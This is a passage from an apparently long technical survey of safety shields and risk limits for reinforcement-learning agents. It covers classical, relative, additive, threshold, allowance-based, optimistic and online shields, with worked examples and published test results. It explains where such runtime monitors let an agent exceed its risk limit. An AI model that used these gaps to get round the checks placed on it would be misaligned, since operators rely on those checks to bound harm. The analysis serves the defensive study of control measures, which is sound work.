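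Barbosa and Löfberg also leave open whether the controller can always find another plan that meets the limit. A strong push might leave the vehicle where every route is too risky, and the calculation would then return no action. Keeping an abort policy ready for that case would help, provided the vehicle is still in an abortable state.

### Limits on expected cost

Many reinforcement-learning methods limit the expected cost of a run instead of the probability of failure. Ono and colleagues object that a limit on expected cost cannot strictly bound the probability of breaking a constraint. The objection does not apply if a run incurs a cost of 1 when it first enters L and no other cost. Its expected total cost then equals its probability of loss, so a limit of 0.05 on expected cost is a 5% risk budget.

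Designers often assign a penalty to loss instead of limiting its probability, but Ono and colleagues note that a penalty does not bound the risk. Suppose a loss counts as 500 hours of wasted work. A fast step on an urgent batch saves an hour and adds about half an hour of expected loss, so the agent takes it. With 30 urgent batches, the fast steps have a total risk of 3.2%. With 300, the agent still takes the fast step each time, and the total risk is 28%. Schmid and colleagues also use a penalty, λ, but they recalculate it for each problem until the policy meets the required probability.

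Reinforcement-learning methods commonly discount future costs, so the expected total cost no longer equals the probability of loss, even when entering L has a cost of 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, a loss at the first step counts in full, a loss 100 steps later counts 37% as much, and a loss 1,000 steps later counts for almost nothing. An agent that takes careful steps forever has an expected discounted cost of 0.1%, far below a limit of 5%, but it is certain to lose the records eventually.

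A discounted limit does say something about short runs. Discounting by 0.99 is equivalent to assuming that each step has a 1% chance of being the last, so the limit covers a run of random length that averages 100 steps. For a run of exactly $T$ steps, every loss counts for at least $0.99^{T-1}$, which gives

$$\Pr(\text{loss within } T \text{ steps}) \le \frac{0.05}{0.99^{\,T-1}}.$$

At 100 steps this bound is 13.5%. From 300 steps on, it is above 100%, so the discounted limit no longer restricts the risk.

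## Shields that judge each action separately

A planner can keep to a risk limit only if it chooses the actions itself. When a learned controller chooses them, engineers can use a shield to block those that are too dangerous. The simplest shields use only the current state and the proposed action, without tracking the risks the system has already taken.

### The classical shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a shield that allows an action only if the controller can still avoid every bad state afterwards, whatever the environment does. Engineers can build it without probabilities, using only a model of what can happen after each action. The model can be coarse as long as it includes everything the real environment can do.

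A computer finds the allowed actions by treating the environment as an opponent. It starts with a list of the bad states and adds every state in which the environment can move to a listed state whatever action the controller takes. It repeats this until the list stops growing. From any state not on the list, the controller can avoid the bad states with certainty. The shield allows exactly the actions that cannot lead to a state on the list.

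Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a 100-litre hot-water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. While the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in each second, and up to 1 litre per second can flow out at any time. After switching the valve, the controller must wait at least three seconds before switching it again. The shield prevents the controller from opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of the strongest inflow would add 6 litres. At 3 litres it prevents the controller from closing the valve, because the tank could be empty before the valve may open again. In both cases the shield has to intervene while the tank is still within its limits, because the controller cannot immediately reverse a switch.

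### Why local checks suffice when no risk is allowed

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, state two guarantees of the classical shield. It makes every policy safe, meaning that the policy has no chance of reaching a bad state, and it never interferes with a policy that was already safe.

A state is secure if some policy can avoid the bad states from there with certainty. Every secure state has at least one action that leads only to secure states, and the shield allows only such actions. A system that starts in a secure state therefore never leaves the secure states, which proves the first guarantee.

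For the second, an action that the shield blocks has some chance of leading to a state that is not secure, and from there every policy has some chance of reaching a bad state. Any policy that might take the action therefore carries some risk, so it was already unsafe.

When the limit is zero, the shield needs no memory because the accumulated risk is always zero. With a limit above zero, whether a risky action is acceptable can depend on the risks the policy took earlier and on those it would have taken if random outcomes had been different. A shield observes only the run that actually happens, and Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between zero and one, no shield can give both guarantees in every model.

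The second guarantee also depends on how precise the model is. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a blocked action would be risky in at least one environment that fits the model, which may not be the real one. For example, closing the valve at 3 litres does no harm if nobody is drawing water.

In the worked example, W is secure because the agent can stop there, but D is not, because both actions in D may lead to L. A careful step may lead to D, so in W the classical shield allows the agent only to stop, and the agent moves no records. This kind of shield suits systems that can do useful work without any risk, which the record-moving agent cannot.

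### Comparing each action with the safest one

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that allows small risks and demonstrates it on PAC-MAN, a video game in which the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase them.

They begin by watching the ghosts in small mazes and counting their moves, sorted by roughly where the player is (near or far, north or south). These counts give the probability of each move. They then build a Markov decision process that contains only what matters for safety, namely the positions of the player and the ghosts and whose turn it is. Leaving out the dots, which affect only the score, shrinks the model of one maze from about $10^{50}$ states to $10^{12}$.

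Next, a model checker (a program that calculates the probabilities of events in such a model) finds the risk of each action. Let $r(s,a)$ be the least possible probability that a ghost catches the player within ten steps if the player takes action $a$ in state $s$ and makes the safest choices from then on. The calculation works backwards from the end, in the same way as the earlier one for the best chance of staying safe. The shield then allows action $a$ only if

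$$\delta \cdot r(s,a) \le \min_{a'} r(s,a').$$

With δ at 1, the shield allows only the safest actions. At 0.5 it also allows actions up to twice as risky as the safest, and at 0 it blocks nothing. The safest action always passes, so the agent always has a move. Engineers can store the risks in a table and change δ during a run. Jansen and colleagues lower δ to relax the shield when the agent stops making progress.

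A model with $10^{12}$ states is still too large to check in one piece. Jansen and colleagues therefore calculate the risks for each position separately, since the game can reach only a small part of the model within ten steps. They also treat each ghost separately and combine the results. They look only ten steps ahead because the probability of a violation over an unlimited run is often one whatever the player does, and because errors in the learned model of the ghosts accumulate with time.

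### The PAC-MAN and warehouse experiments

Jansen and colleagues trained a simple learning agent for 300 games in each of four mazes, with and without the shield. The agent gained 10 points for each dot and 500 for clearing the maze, and lost 1 point for each step and 500 if a ghost caught it.

| Maze | Ghosts | Average score without shield | Average score with shield | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
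|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

The shield raised the score in every maze, but its effect on winning almost disappeared as the number of ghosts grew. A game ends only when the player wins or a ghost catches it, so in the largest maze the ghosts caught the shielded player in practically every game. Its score was higher there because it collected more dots before the ghosts caught it. Jansen and colleagues explain that with three or four ghosts, a shield that looks ten steps ahead cannot stop the ghosts from surrounding the player before it finishes.

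Their second test used a forklift robot that had to carry packages to a warehouse exit without colliding with other forklifts. They shielded only its decisions at the crossings nearest the exit, where traffic was heaviest. The robot delivered all its packages in 16% of runs with no shield, in 31% with two shielded crossings and in 71% with eight. Shielding more than eight crossings made little difference.

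These results show that a shield can greatly help a weak learner. The agent saw only a few hand-picked features, such as the distance to the nearest dot, and it lost nearly every PAC-MAN game without a shield. The results are weaker evidence of how much a shield would help a competent controller.

### Three rules for the record-moving agent

A shield can also judge an action by how much risk it adds, or by its total risk. Under an additive rule, the risk of an action may exceed that of the safest one by at most a fixed tolerance. Under a threshold rule, the lowest possible risk after the action must stay below a fixed limit over a stated number of steps. The review *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) uses a threshold rule.

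The table applies all three rules to the worked example. Each action's risk is the lowest probability of ever losing the records after taking it.

| State | Action | Least risk afterwards | Relative rule, δ = 0.5 | Additive rule, tolerance 0.00002 | Threshold rule, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | stop | 0 | allow | allow | allow |
| W | careful step | 0.0000104 | block | allow | allow |
| W | fast step | 0.00109 | block | block | allow |
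| D | repair | 0.0104 | allow | allow | allow |
| D | stop at once | 0.1 | block | block | block |

The relative rule fails in W because stopping there has zero risk. Any other risk is infinitely many times larger, so the rule blocks every other step for any δ above zero. Heck and colleagues saw the same effect in all their test problems, each of which had a risk-free policy. The rule can also be lax where the danger is greatest. With δ at 0.1, it would let the agent stop at once in D, with a 10% chance of losing the records, yet block a careful step in W with a risk of one in 96,000.

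The additive rule seems much more sensible because it allows careful steps and repairs but blocks both fast steps and the dangerous stop. But an agent that keeps working under this shield eventually loses the records with probability one. Since W is the same state each time, a shield that allows the first careful step allows every later one. Changing the tolerance doesn't solve the problem. Below 0.0000104 the shield blocks every careful step, and at or above that it allows all of them, so no tolerance lets the agent take 4,800 careful steps and then makes it stop.

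The threshold rule is even weaker. After a fast step the agent is nearly always back in W, where it could stop, so the lowest achievable risk is only 0.11% and a 5% threshold permits the step. It permits every later fast step for the same reason.

### The assumption that the agent behaves well afterwards

All three rules score an action by assuming the controller makes the safest possible choices afterwards. This assumption is right for an abort, and in the worked example the least risk after an action equals the chance that an abort started at that point would fail. A threshold shield therefore checks whether the agent could still abort after the next step, but it does not limit the chance that the agent loses this ability at some point in the run.

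The rule can fail within two steps. In an example by Heck and colleagues, an agent makes two choices and then faces an unavoidable 10% risk. Each choice is between a safe action and one with a 10% risk. If the limit is 20%, the rule allows the risky action each time, because its risk and the final risk combine to 19%. An agent that takes both risky actions has a total risk of 27.1%.

Jansen and colleagues acknowledge the problem and consider assuming the worst about later actions instead. A shield could then guarantee that a run's risk stays below its limit, but they warn that the shield may become too restrictive or leave the agent with no allowed action. For the record-moving agent, a careful step would count as certain loss because the agent might take fast steps forever afterwards, so the shield would again allow only stopping.

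Koenighofer and colleagues chose their rule knowing that it can let an agent exceed the overall limit. They object that methods that count past risks tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and that these methods block actions because of risks the agent has already survived. The last objection is fair if each moment is judged afresh, but under a limit on a whole run, risks the agent has survived still count toward it, as the replanning example showed.

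Recent shields still make the same choice. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows any action from which the agent can meet the threshold "when ignoring past risk". In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), if no action in a state meets the threshold, the shield allows every action whose risk is within a margin κ of the safest action's risk. This margin must be chosen carefully. For example, with a threshold of 0.5%, the record-moving agent has no acceptable action in D, and a κ of 0.1 would let it stop at once as well as repair.

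### When the length of the run is known

The additive rule does limit the risk of a run with a fixed number of steps. Let $r_0$ be the least risk at the start and τ the tolerance. Each allowed action raises the least risk by at most τ on average, and the least risk is 1 once the records are lost. The argument for barrier certificates then gives

$$\Pr(\text{loss within } T \text{ steps}) \le r_0 + \tau T.$$

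With a tolerance of 0.00002 and a start in W, the bound is 2% over 1,000 steps, while the true risk is 1.0% if every step is careful. If the operators accept a bound of 5%, the run can last 2,500 steps. The shield does not count steps, so they need another way to end the run on time.

The relative rule has no comparable bound. With δ at 0.5, each action may double the minimum risk, so a system whose risk starts at 0.1% could reach 100% after ten actions.

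### What these shields are good for

Checking an action takes little more than looking up a number and comparing it with another. Heck and colleagues measured between 2,200 and 3,000 checks per second on a single processor core for the classical, relative and additive shields, including the time to simulate the system.

Shields can also make learning faster, because the agent spends less time on failures. Alshiekh and colleagues tested this with a simulated car learning to drive round a block. The shielded car learned faster and never hit a wall, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In the water-tank test, both agents found the best policy, but the shielded one found it much sooner. In *Seaquest*, a submarine game, the shield prevented every violation of two safety rules but did not change the score.

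A shield that tolerates a little risk may help more than one that tolerates none. Koenighofer and colleagues trained a simulated drone to deliver a package among buildings, with a 5% chance in each cell that the wind would push it off course. Their shields looked 20 steps ahead with thresholds of 0%, 3% and 5%. Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes, but the drones with thresholds of 3% and 5% learned faster and earned more reward than the unshielded drone or the one with a threshold of 0%, which had to take a longer route around a building. Koenighofer and colleagues warn that a strict shield can also slow learning by keeping the agent away from situations it could learn from.

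For an operator with a total risk limit, these shields are mainly useful for removing plainly dangerous actions. The additive shield in the worked example blocks fast steps and would also stop the agent from wiping both databases to finish early. The 0.2% cap per action, suggested earlier as a supplement to a joint limit, is a shield of this type.

Such a shield protects only against dangers that its model contains, so it will let the agent enter a state that the model wrongly treats as harmless. Engineers must also keep the shield running after training. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that an agent may go on proposing dangerous actions if it receives the reward for the safe actions the shield substitutes.

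## Shields that limit the risk of a whole run

To stop the record-moving agent at the right moment, a shield needs some memory of the risks already taken. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) store this memory by attaching to each state a number between 0 and 1, the highest probability of loss allowed for the rest of the run. They call it a safety level, but a higher level permits more risk, so "risk allowance" describes it better.

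### Passing the allowance on

At the start of a run, the allowance equals the limit for the whole run. Let $q$ be the current allowance and let $r(s)$ be the least possible probability of ever reaching L from state $s$. When the agent chooses an action $a$, it also sets an allowance $q'(s')$ for every state $s'$ that might come next. The shield accepts the choice if

$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,q'(s') \le q \qquad\text{and}\qquad q'(s') \ge r(s') \ \text{ for every } s'.$$

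The allowance may therefore rise or fall from one step to the next, but it may not rise on average. It also may not drop below the lowest risk that any policy could achieve. In L that lowest risk is 1, so L always gets an allowance of 1, and an action that may lead directly to L uses up part of the allowance. If the agent picks its action at random, the average is also taken over the actions it might pick.

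Suppose the record-moving agent starts in W with an allowance of 5% and always gives D the same allowance as W. A careful step cannot lead directly to L, so the allowance stays at 5% whether or not the step damages the records. In D, a repair leads to L with probability 0.01 and back to D with probability 0.04. If D keeps its allowance of 5%, the allowance $w$ for the return to W must satisfy

$$0.95w + 0.04 \times 0.05 + 0.01 \times 1 \le 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\quad w \le 0.04.$$

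The agent's remaining risk allowance is 4% after one damage and repair, 3.0% after two, 2.0% after three and 0.94% after four. The first damage uses up 1.04 percentage points of the initial 5%, leaving 3.96%. Only the 98.96% of runs that survive the repair can use this remainder, so their allowance is 3.96% divided by 98.96%, or 4%.

With 0.94% left, the agent can no longer give D the same allowance as W, because even the safest policy has a 1.04% risk from D. It has to give D 1.04% and make up the difference by lowering W's allowance a little at each step. It can take 2,290 more careful steps this way before the allowance is too small for another. If a fifth damage comes sooner, the agent has no allowance left after repairing it and must stop.

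This shield allows as much careful work as the simpler rule of counting steps. For any agent that takes only careful steps and repairs all damage, the total risk is the average number of careful steps times one in 96,000, so a 5% limit allows an average of 4,800 careful steps. The allowance is more useful when the agent mixes careful steps, fast steps and repairs, because the shield can account for any sequence of them without a separate rule for each. For example, a fast step from W lowers the allowance from 5% to 4.9%.

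### Why the total stays within the limit

Induction on $n$ shows that, from any state with allowance $q$, the probability of reaching L within $n$ steps is at most $q$. This holds for $n=0$ because the probability is 0 outside L and the allowance is 1 in L. Suppose it holds for $n$ steps. The probability of reaching L within $n+1$ steps is the average, over the possible next states, of the probability of reaching it within $n$ steps from there. Each of those probabilities is at most the allowance of that state, and the allowances average at most $q$. The bound therefore holds for every $n$, and so for a run of unlimited length.

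The argument is the same as for a barrier certificate, whose average value also never rises. Engineers fix a barrier certificate's number for each state beforehand, but here the agent sets the numbers as it goes. The proof covers any choices the agent makes, so the limit holds for every run, both during and after training.

The second condition keeps the allowance from falling below the least achievable risk, so an agent with an allowance of 4% is in a state from which the safest policy fails with probability at most 4%. In the worked example, the safest policy always ends in S or L, so an abort started from such a state succeeds with probability at least 96% if it has enough time.

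### Where the agent may put its allowance

The agent could also treat W and D differently, giving D the minimum of 1.04% and leaving the rest to W. W's allowance would then rise slightly after each careful step without damage, because the agent would have kept less for the damage that did not happen. After 3,217 such steps, the allowance would be above 99.9%, and the shield would let the agent do almost anything, including wiping both databases.

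The total risk would still be 5%, because only 4% of runs go that long without damage, and the other 96% stop after one repair, with a 1.04% chance of loss. This policy too meets the limit in a way no operator wants. The shield permits it because Hamel-De le Court and colleagues designed the shield to allow every policy that meets the limit. Any such policy can pass if the agent sets each allowance to the policy's true remaining risk, because those allowances always meet both conditions. The researchers prove that the best policy under the shield is therefore the best of all policies within the limit. They discount future rewards but not the risk.

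Operators could rule out such policies by capping the allowance. If the allowance is capped at 5% in every state except L, every state the agent reaches before a loss is abortable with probability at least 95%, given enough time. The cap reduces performance somewhat, as the per-action cap did in planning.

### Calculating the least risks

The shield needs the least achievable risk from every state. A computer usually finds it by starting from zero and repeating the backward calculation, which approaches the true value from below. For D, the first round gives 1%, the second gives 1.04%, and later rounds change only later decimal places. If engineers stopped after the first round, the shield could leave the agent in D with an allowance of 1%, and neither action would meet the rule.

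Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use an upper bound on each risk. They also require that, in every state, at least one action keeps the average of these bounds from rising, so the agent always has an allowed action. If the bounds are slightly too high, the agent loses a little performance but the limit on risk still holds.

The limit holds only for the probabilities in the model. Suppose that 2% of repairs really lead to L and 94% to W, while the shield assumes 1% and 95%. An agent that uses its whole 5% allowance on careful steps, passing it on equally as before, would lose the records in about 9.8% of runs. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues describe knowing the safety probabilities as a strong assumption, and suggest that a later method could learn cautious estimates of them during training. *ProSh* (2025) is about probabilistic shields for model-free reinforcement learning, in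 which the agent learns without a model of its environment.

### Tests of the allowance shield

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues trained agents in six simulated environments, each with its own risk limit. They combined their shield with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, and compared it with PPO alone and with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, two algorithms designed to learn behavior that stays within a limit.

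| Environment | Unsafe event | Risk limit | Steps per run | States in the safety model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | refilling the buffer fast more than 20 times | 0.1% | 40 | 462 |
| Colour bomb, small grid | stepping on a bomb | 5% | 100 | 81 |
| Colour bomb, large grid | stepping on a bomb | 5% | 250 | 900 |
| Bridge crossing, two layouts | falling into lava | 1% | 600 | 400 |
| PAC-MAN with one ghost | meeting the ghost | 1% | 1,000 | about 100,000 |

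The shielded agent stayed within the limit in every environment, both during and after training. In the colour bomb and bridge environments, it learned to earn almost the maximum reward of 1. It usually learned slightly more slowly than PPO alone, but much more slowly on the bridges, because the quickest way across runs through the lava and it had to find a longer one.

CPO and PPO-Lagrangian mostly seemed to learn to stay within the limit, but they failed to learn the task in some environments. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suspected that very strict limits slow these algorithms down, so they repeated the comparison with a limit of 50%. CPO then solved the small colour bomb grid and media streaming, though much more slowly than the shielded agent. PPO-Lagrangian solved neither.

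The comparison is a little unfair to CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, which have to learn the dangers by trial and error, while the shield starts with an exact model of them. PAC-MAN is the most demanding test, but it has only one ghost, which was the easy case in the tests by Jansen and colleagues.

### Why no shield can be both safe and unobtrusive

With the allowance shield, the agent must choose an action and also divide its allowance among the possible next states. It learns to divide the allowance by training inside the shield. But operators often want to put a shield around a finished agent that only proposes actions. Heck and colleagues study shields for such agents. These shields may use the whole history of the run, including the probabilities with which the agent randomly chose among actions.

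They prove that no such shield can always guarantee both safety and non-interference with safe policies, using an example with five states. The start state leads to a left state or a right state, with probability 0.5 each. In both, the agent can take a safe action, which leads to a good end, or a fatal one, which leads to a bad end. The probability of a bad end may be at most 0.5.

An agent that takes the fatal action on only one side, left or right, reaches a bad end with probability 50%, which is within the limit. An agent that takes it on both sides is certain to reach a bad end.

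Now suppose a shield had both guarantees, and a run has reached the left state, where the agent proposes the fatal action. If the shield changes this choice, it interferes with a safe policy, because an agent that takes the fatal action only on the left is within the limit, and its run looks identical so far. If the shield allows the fatal action on the left, it must change it on the right, or an agent that takes it on both sides would exceed the limit. But then it interferes with an agent that takes the fatal action only on the right, which is also within the limit. Making the fatal action less likely instead of blocking it doesn't help, because that still changes the agent's behaviour.

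The proof extends to any limit Δ between zero and one. Let $x$ be the smaller of $\Delta/2$ and $(1-\Delta)/2$, and let the start lead to the four other states with these probabilities:

| Left state | Right state | Bad end | Good end |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | $x$ | $\Delta - x$ | $1-\Delta-x$ |

An agent that takes the fatal action on one side has a total risk of $x + (\Delta - x) = \Delta$. One that takes it on both sides has a risk of $\Delta + x$, which is over the limit, and the same argument applies. With a limit of 5%, for example, $x$ is 2.5%, and the two risks are 5% and 7.5%.

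The same difficulty arises with the record-moving agent. Suppose it has just repaired some damage and proposes thirty fast steps. These may be within the limit if the agent would have stopped early in the runs without damage, but may exceed it if the agent would have taken fast steps there too. The shield has only the history of this run, which does not show what the agent would have done in the others.

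The allowance shield avoids the theorem's limitation because the agent must set an allowance for each possible next state before one is reached at random. In the five-state example, the agent would have to divide a total allowance of 100% between the left and right states, for instance by giving all of it to one of them. The shield then holds the agent to that division. Operators can also set the division in advance, such as by giving every next state the same allowance where the rule permits it. The shield then works with any agent, but it will block some safe policies.

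### Assuming the best or the worst about other runs

A shield that receives no allowances must assume something about what the agent would have done in other runs. Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield, which assumes the safest possible behaviour everywhere else, and a pessimistic one, which assumes the most dangerous.

The optimistic shield keeps a running sum called incurred risk. For each step of the run so far, it takes the least risk achievable after the agent's choice, subtracts the least risk achievable before it, and multiplies the difference by the probability that a run would follow the same path up to that step. The shield allows a choice as long as the sum is no more than the limit minus the least risk achievable at the start.

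The pessimistic shield adds up incurred safety in the same way but uses the greatest possible risk instead of the least. The sum measures how much the agent's choices have already reduced the worst-case risk. The shield lets the agent choose freely only once the sum reaches the greatest possible risk at the start minus the limit.

The earlier example illustrates both shields. The agent faces two optional 10% risks followed by an unavoidable one, under a limit of 20%. The total risk ranges from 10% to 27.1%. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin to make its first choice.

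- The incurred risk is 0.045, and the optimistic shield's budget is $0.2 - 0.1 = 0.1$, so it allows the coin toss. If the agent behaved as safely as possible afterwards, its total risk would be 14.5%.
- The incurred safety is 0.0405, and the pessimistic shield requires $0.271 - 0.2 = 0.071$, so it doesn't allow the coin toss. If the agent took the risky action next, its total risk would be 23.05%.

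In this example, the optimistic shield fails in the way that the pessimistic one guards against. If the agent takes the risky action at its second choice, the incurred risk rises to at most 0.09, which is within the budget of 0.1. The shield therefore permits a policy with a total risk of 23.05%, above the limit of 20%.

Heck and colleagues prove a strong guarantee and a weak one for each shield. The optimistic shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it guarantees only that some safe policy would have made the same choices along the run that happened. The pessimistic shield makes every policy safe and interferes only if some unsafe policy would have made the same choices so far. When the limit is zero, both shields are identical to the classical shield.

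### The two shields on the record-moving agent

Under a 5% limit, the optimistic shield never blocks a careful step. The first one adds 0.0000104 to the incurred risk. The second adds 0.999 times as much, because a run gets through the first step without damage with probability 0.999, and each later step again adds 0.999 times as much as the one before. The sum for a run without damage therefore never exceeds

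$$0.0000104 \times (1 + 0.999 + 0.999^2 + \cdots) = 0.0000104 \times 1{,}000 = 0.0104.$$

Repairs add nothing to the incurred risk, because repairing is the safest action in D. After any damage, the probability of the exact run is at least a thousand times smaller, so later careful steps add almost nothing. The incurred risk therefore never exceeds 1.04%, even though an agent that repairs and carries on forever is certain to lose the records.

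The same flaw is clearer with fast steps. In a run without damage, the optimistic shield permits 60 of them and then makes the agent stop. But in a run with damage, the later steps count for so little that the shield nearly always lets the agent take fast steps forever. About 45% of runs have damage or a direct loss within the first 60 fast steps, so an agent that always proposes fast steps and repairs loses the records in about 45% of runs, nine times the limit. This happens because the shield is most permissive in unlikely runs, which include those that have already had an accident.

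The pessimistic shield has the opposite problem. The greatest possible risk from W is 100%, and it is still 100% after a careful step, so the step adds no incurred safety and the shield blocks it. The agent can only stop, as under the classical shield. An odd exception arises if the agent first chooses at random whether to stop, with a 95% chance of stopping. It then has all the incurred safety it needs, and the shield allows any action in the other 5% of cases.

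### Building a shield that cannot allow more

Some shields fall between these two and are safe but less cautious. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield saturated if it cannot allow any further policy without becoming unsafe. In the five-state example, one saturated shield allows the fatal action only on the left and another only on the right. Others divide the risk, for example by allowing the action with probability up to 30% on the left and up to 70% on the right. Someone has to choose among them, because none allows every policy that another does.

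One rule lets the record-moving agent take 4,800 careful steps and repair any damage, after which the agent may only stop. The rule's true risk is 4.88%, so it is safe under a 5% limit, but it is not saturated because it could allow 124 more careful steps.

Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but the proof doesn't provide a way to compute one. They therefore build shields from a log of an agent's proposals, where each entry consists of a history and the choice the agent proposed there. The construction starts with the classical shield and takes the entries one at a time. It adds the choice to those the shield allows, calculates the highest risk that any agent could now reach, and keeps the addition only if that risk is within the limit. The result gets closer to a saturated shield as the log grows. The order of the log matters, since an early addition may leave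 too little room under the limit for a later, more useful one.

The same construction can run while the agent works. This online shield starts without any data, blocks a risky choice the first time the agent proposes it, and may allow it from the next run on. It must not change during a run. In the five-state example, a shield that updated itself immediately would allow the fatal action on the left in runs that went left and on the right in runs that went right, so it would never block an agent that takes the action on both sides.

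These shields learn slowly when they use the full history. On the record-moving agent's first job, the online shield would make it stop when it proposed a careful step. On its second job it could take one careful step, and each later job could be at most one careful step longer than the longest before it. The agent would therefore need at least 4,800 jobs to take 4,800 careful steps in a single job. The 5% limit also applies to each job separately, so over 100 jobs that each used the full 5%, the operators would lose at least one set of records with probability 99.4%.

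Heck and colleagues also test memoryless shields, which ignore the history and so learn faster. In the worked example, such a shield could allow an agent that, on each visit to W, stops with probability one in 5,000 and otherwise takes a careful step. That agent's total risk is just under 5%.

### Tests on four small models

Heck and colleagues compared their shields on four simulated problems. The first is a 15-state corridor with slippery cells and a pit. In the second, which has 797 states, a controller must serve as many requests as possible before a battery runs out. The other two involve delivering packages by drone and have 1,859 and about 87,000 states. On each problem, they tested a greedy agent that ignored safety, a timid agent trained to prefer safe choices, and an agent that acted at random. Each agent ran under three risk limits, which ranged from 5% to 20% in the corridor and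 from 1% to 20% in the other problems.

The table shows some of the results. "Loss" is the probability of reaching a bad state, and "allowed" is the share of the agent's proposed choices that the shield left unchanged. The classical shield kept the loss at zero throughout.

| Problem and agent | Limit | Loss, no shield | Loss, additive shield | Loss, online shield | Allowed, classical | Allowed, additive | Allowed, online |
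|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, greedy | 10% | 12.5% | 0% | 10.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 20.4% |
| Power management, greedy | 1% | 47.9% | 47.9% | 1.0% | 77.1% | nearly 100% | 79.0% |
| Small drone, greedy | 5% | 24.0% | 0.1% | 4.9% | 20.7% | 21.1% | 25.4% |
| Small drone, random | 1% | 96.2% | 5.2% | 0% | 72.2% | 83.9% | 72.1% |
| Large drone, greedy | 20% | 91.2% | 13.9% | 19.7% | 16.0% | 91.5% | 73.3% |

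The additive shield was unpredictable. In power management it allowed almost every choice, and the greedy agent failed as often as with no shield. In the corridor at a 10% limit, it allowed no more than the classical shield. In power management with a limit of 0.01, the greedy agent's loss was 0.010 with the online shield and 0.479 without it. The online shield also allowed slightly more of the agent's choices than the classical shield, which allowed 77.1%.

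The gain in power management was larger with looser limits. The online shield allowed 83.9% of choices at a limit of 5% and 87.0% at 20%. A shield built beforehand from a million logged steps was only slightly more permissive than the online one, and in most cases came close to its final level after 40,000 steps.

On the large drone problem, the additive shield stayed within the 20% limit and allowed many more choices than the online shield. The online shield did not help the random agent on the small drone problem at any limit. This is probably because a random agent rarely repeats a history, so the shield can seldom use what it has learned.

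Their optimistic shield often broke the limit. The random agent using it failed in about 78% of runs on the large drone problem, even at a limit of 1%. The pessimistic shield allowed almost exactly the same choices as the classical shield.

All the shields were fast. The optimistic and pessimistic shields, which only keep a running total, handled 1,500 to 2,600 checks per second on one processor core, including the simulation. The online shield handled 700 to 1,800 and added at most about 430 megabytes of memory. It slowed down as runs grew longer, from 2,200 checks per second with 10-step runs to 300 with 200-step runs on the small drone problem. If it kept slowing in proportion to run length, a run of 5,000 steps would get about a dozen checks per second, which is probably still enough for an agent that waits on a language model at every step.

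The tests are too small to show how these shields would work on long runs. Heck and colleagues measured only the first 50 steps of each run. At that length, a 1% limit allows a risk of about one in 5,000 per step, roughly twenty times the risk of a careful step in the worked example. They estimated the online shield's losses from at least 60,000 simulated runs. That is enough for limits of 1% or more, but if the true risk were one in a million, those runs would probably include no failures.

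Every problem also had a policy with no risk, so the shields always had a risk-free action available at the start. An agent that can enter states like D, which have no risk-free way out, depends much more on how the shield divides the remaining risk. The share of allowed choices is also a rough measure of usefulness, because it gives crucial and trivial choices equal weight, and blocking a single crucial one may ruin a task.

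Heck and colleagues evaluated each shield on the same model that the shield used, so their tests cannot show how much protection remains when the model's probabilities are wrong.

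## Guarantees estimated from samples and logs

The plans and shields described so far mostly rely on known probabilities. Operators rarely know these and usually have to estimate them from logs of past runs or a limited number of test runs. Because the estimates may be wrong, a guarantee based on data has the form "the risk is at most ε, with confidence 1−δ".

### Two numbers that differ in kind

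If ε is 5%, at most one future run in twenty ends in a loss on average. The number δ limits the probability that the data produce a bound below the true risk. Suppose a thousand companies run identical agents, and each computes a bound at 95% confidence (δ = 5%) from its own logs. Up to about 50 of them will have logs so favourable that their bound is below the true risk.

If ε and δ are both 5%, the chance that a single future run ends in a loss, allowing for the chance that the logs gave a wrong bound, is at most $0.05 + 0.95\times0.05$, or 9.75%. Over many runs the two risks differ, because an unlucky run loses one set of records, while an unlucky log leaves the company with a bound that is wrong for every later run.

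### What a clean record proves

Suppose each trial fails with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that $n$ trials all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is so large that this chance is below 5%, a clean record would be a surprise, so at 95% confidence a tester can rule that $p$ out. The largest $p$ that remains satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

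Showing that a step fails at most once in 100,000 times therefore takes about 300,000 steps without a failure. If one step fails, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$, and the tester needs about 474,000 steps. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% takes 2.3 times as many steps, while cutting the risk by a factor of ten takes ten times as many.

To show that the record-moving agent can take 4,800 careful steps with at most a 5% risk of loss, a tester needs about 288,000 careful steps, or 60 complete runs, without a loss. The tester must follow each step through to the end of any repair. A system that only just meets a requirement will almost always fail such a test. To pass the test of 300,000 steps 95% of the time, a system needs a true failure rate of about one in 5.8 million steps.

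The trials must also resemble the steps the system will take in use. If 1% of the company's databases have an unusual format that the tests never included, and a careful step on those loses the records one time in ten, the true loss rate is one in 1,000, but the 300,000 clean steps would still give a bound of one in 100,000.

### Testing one stage at a time

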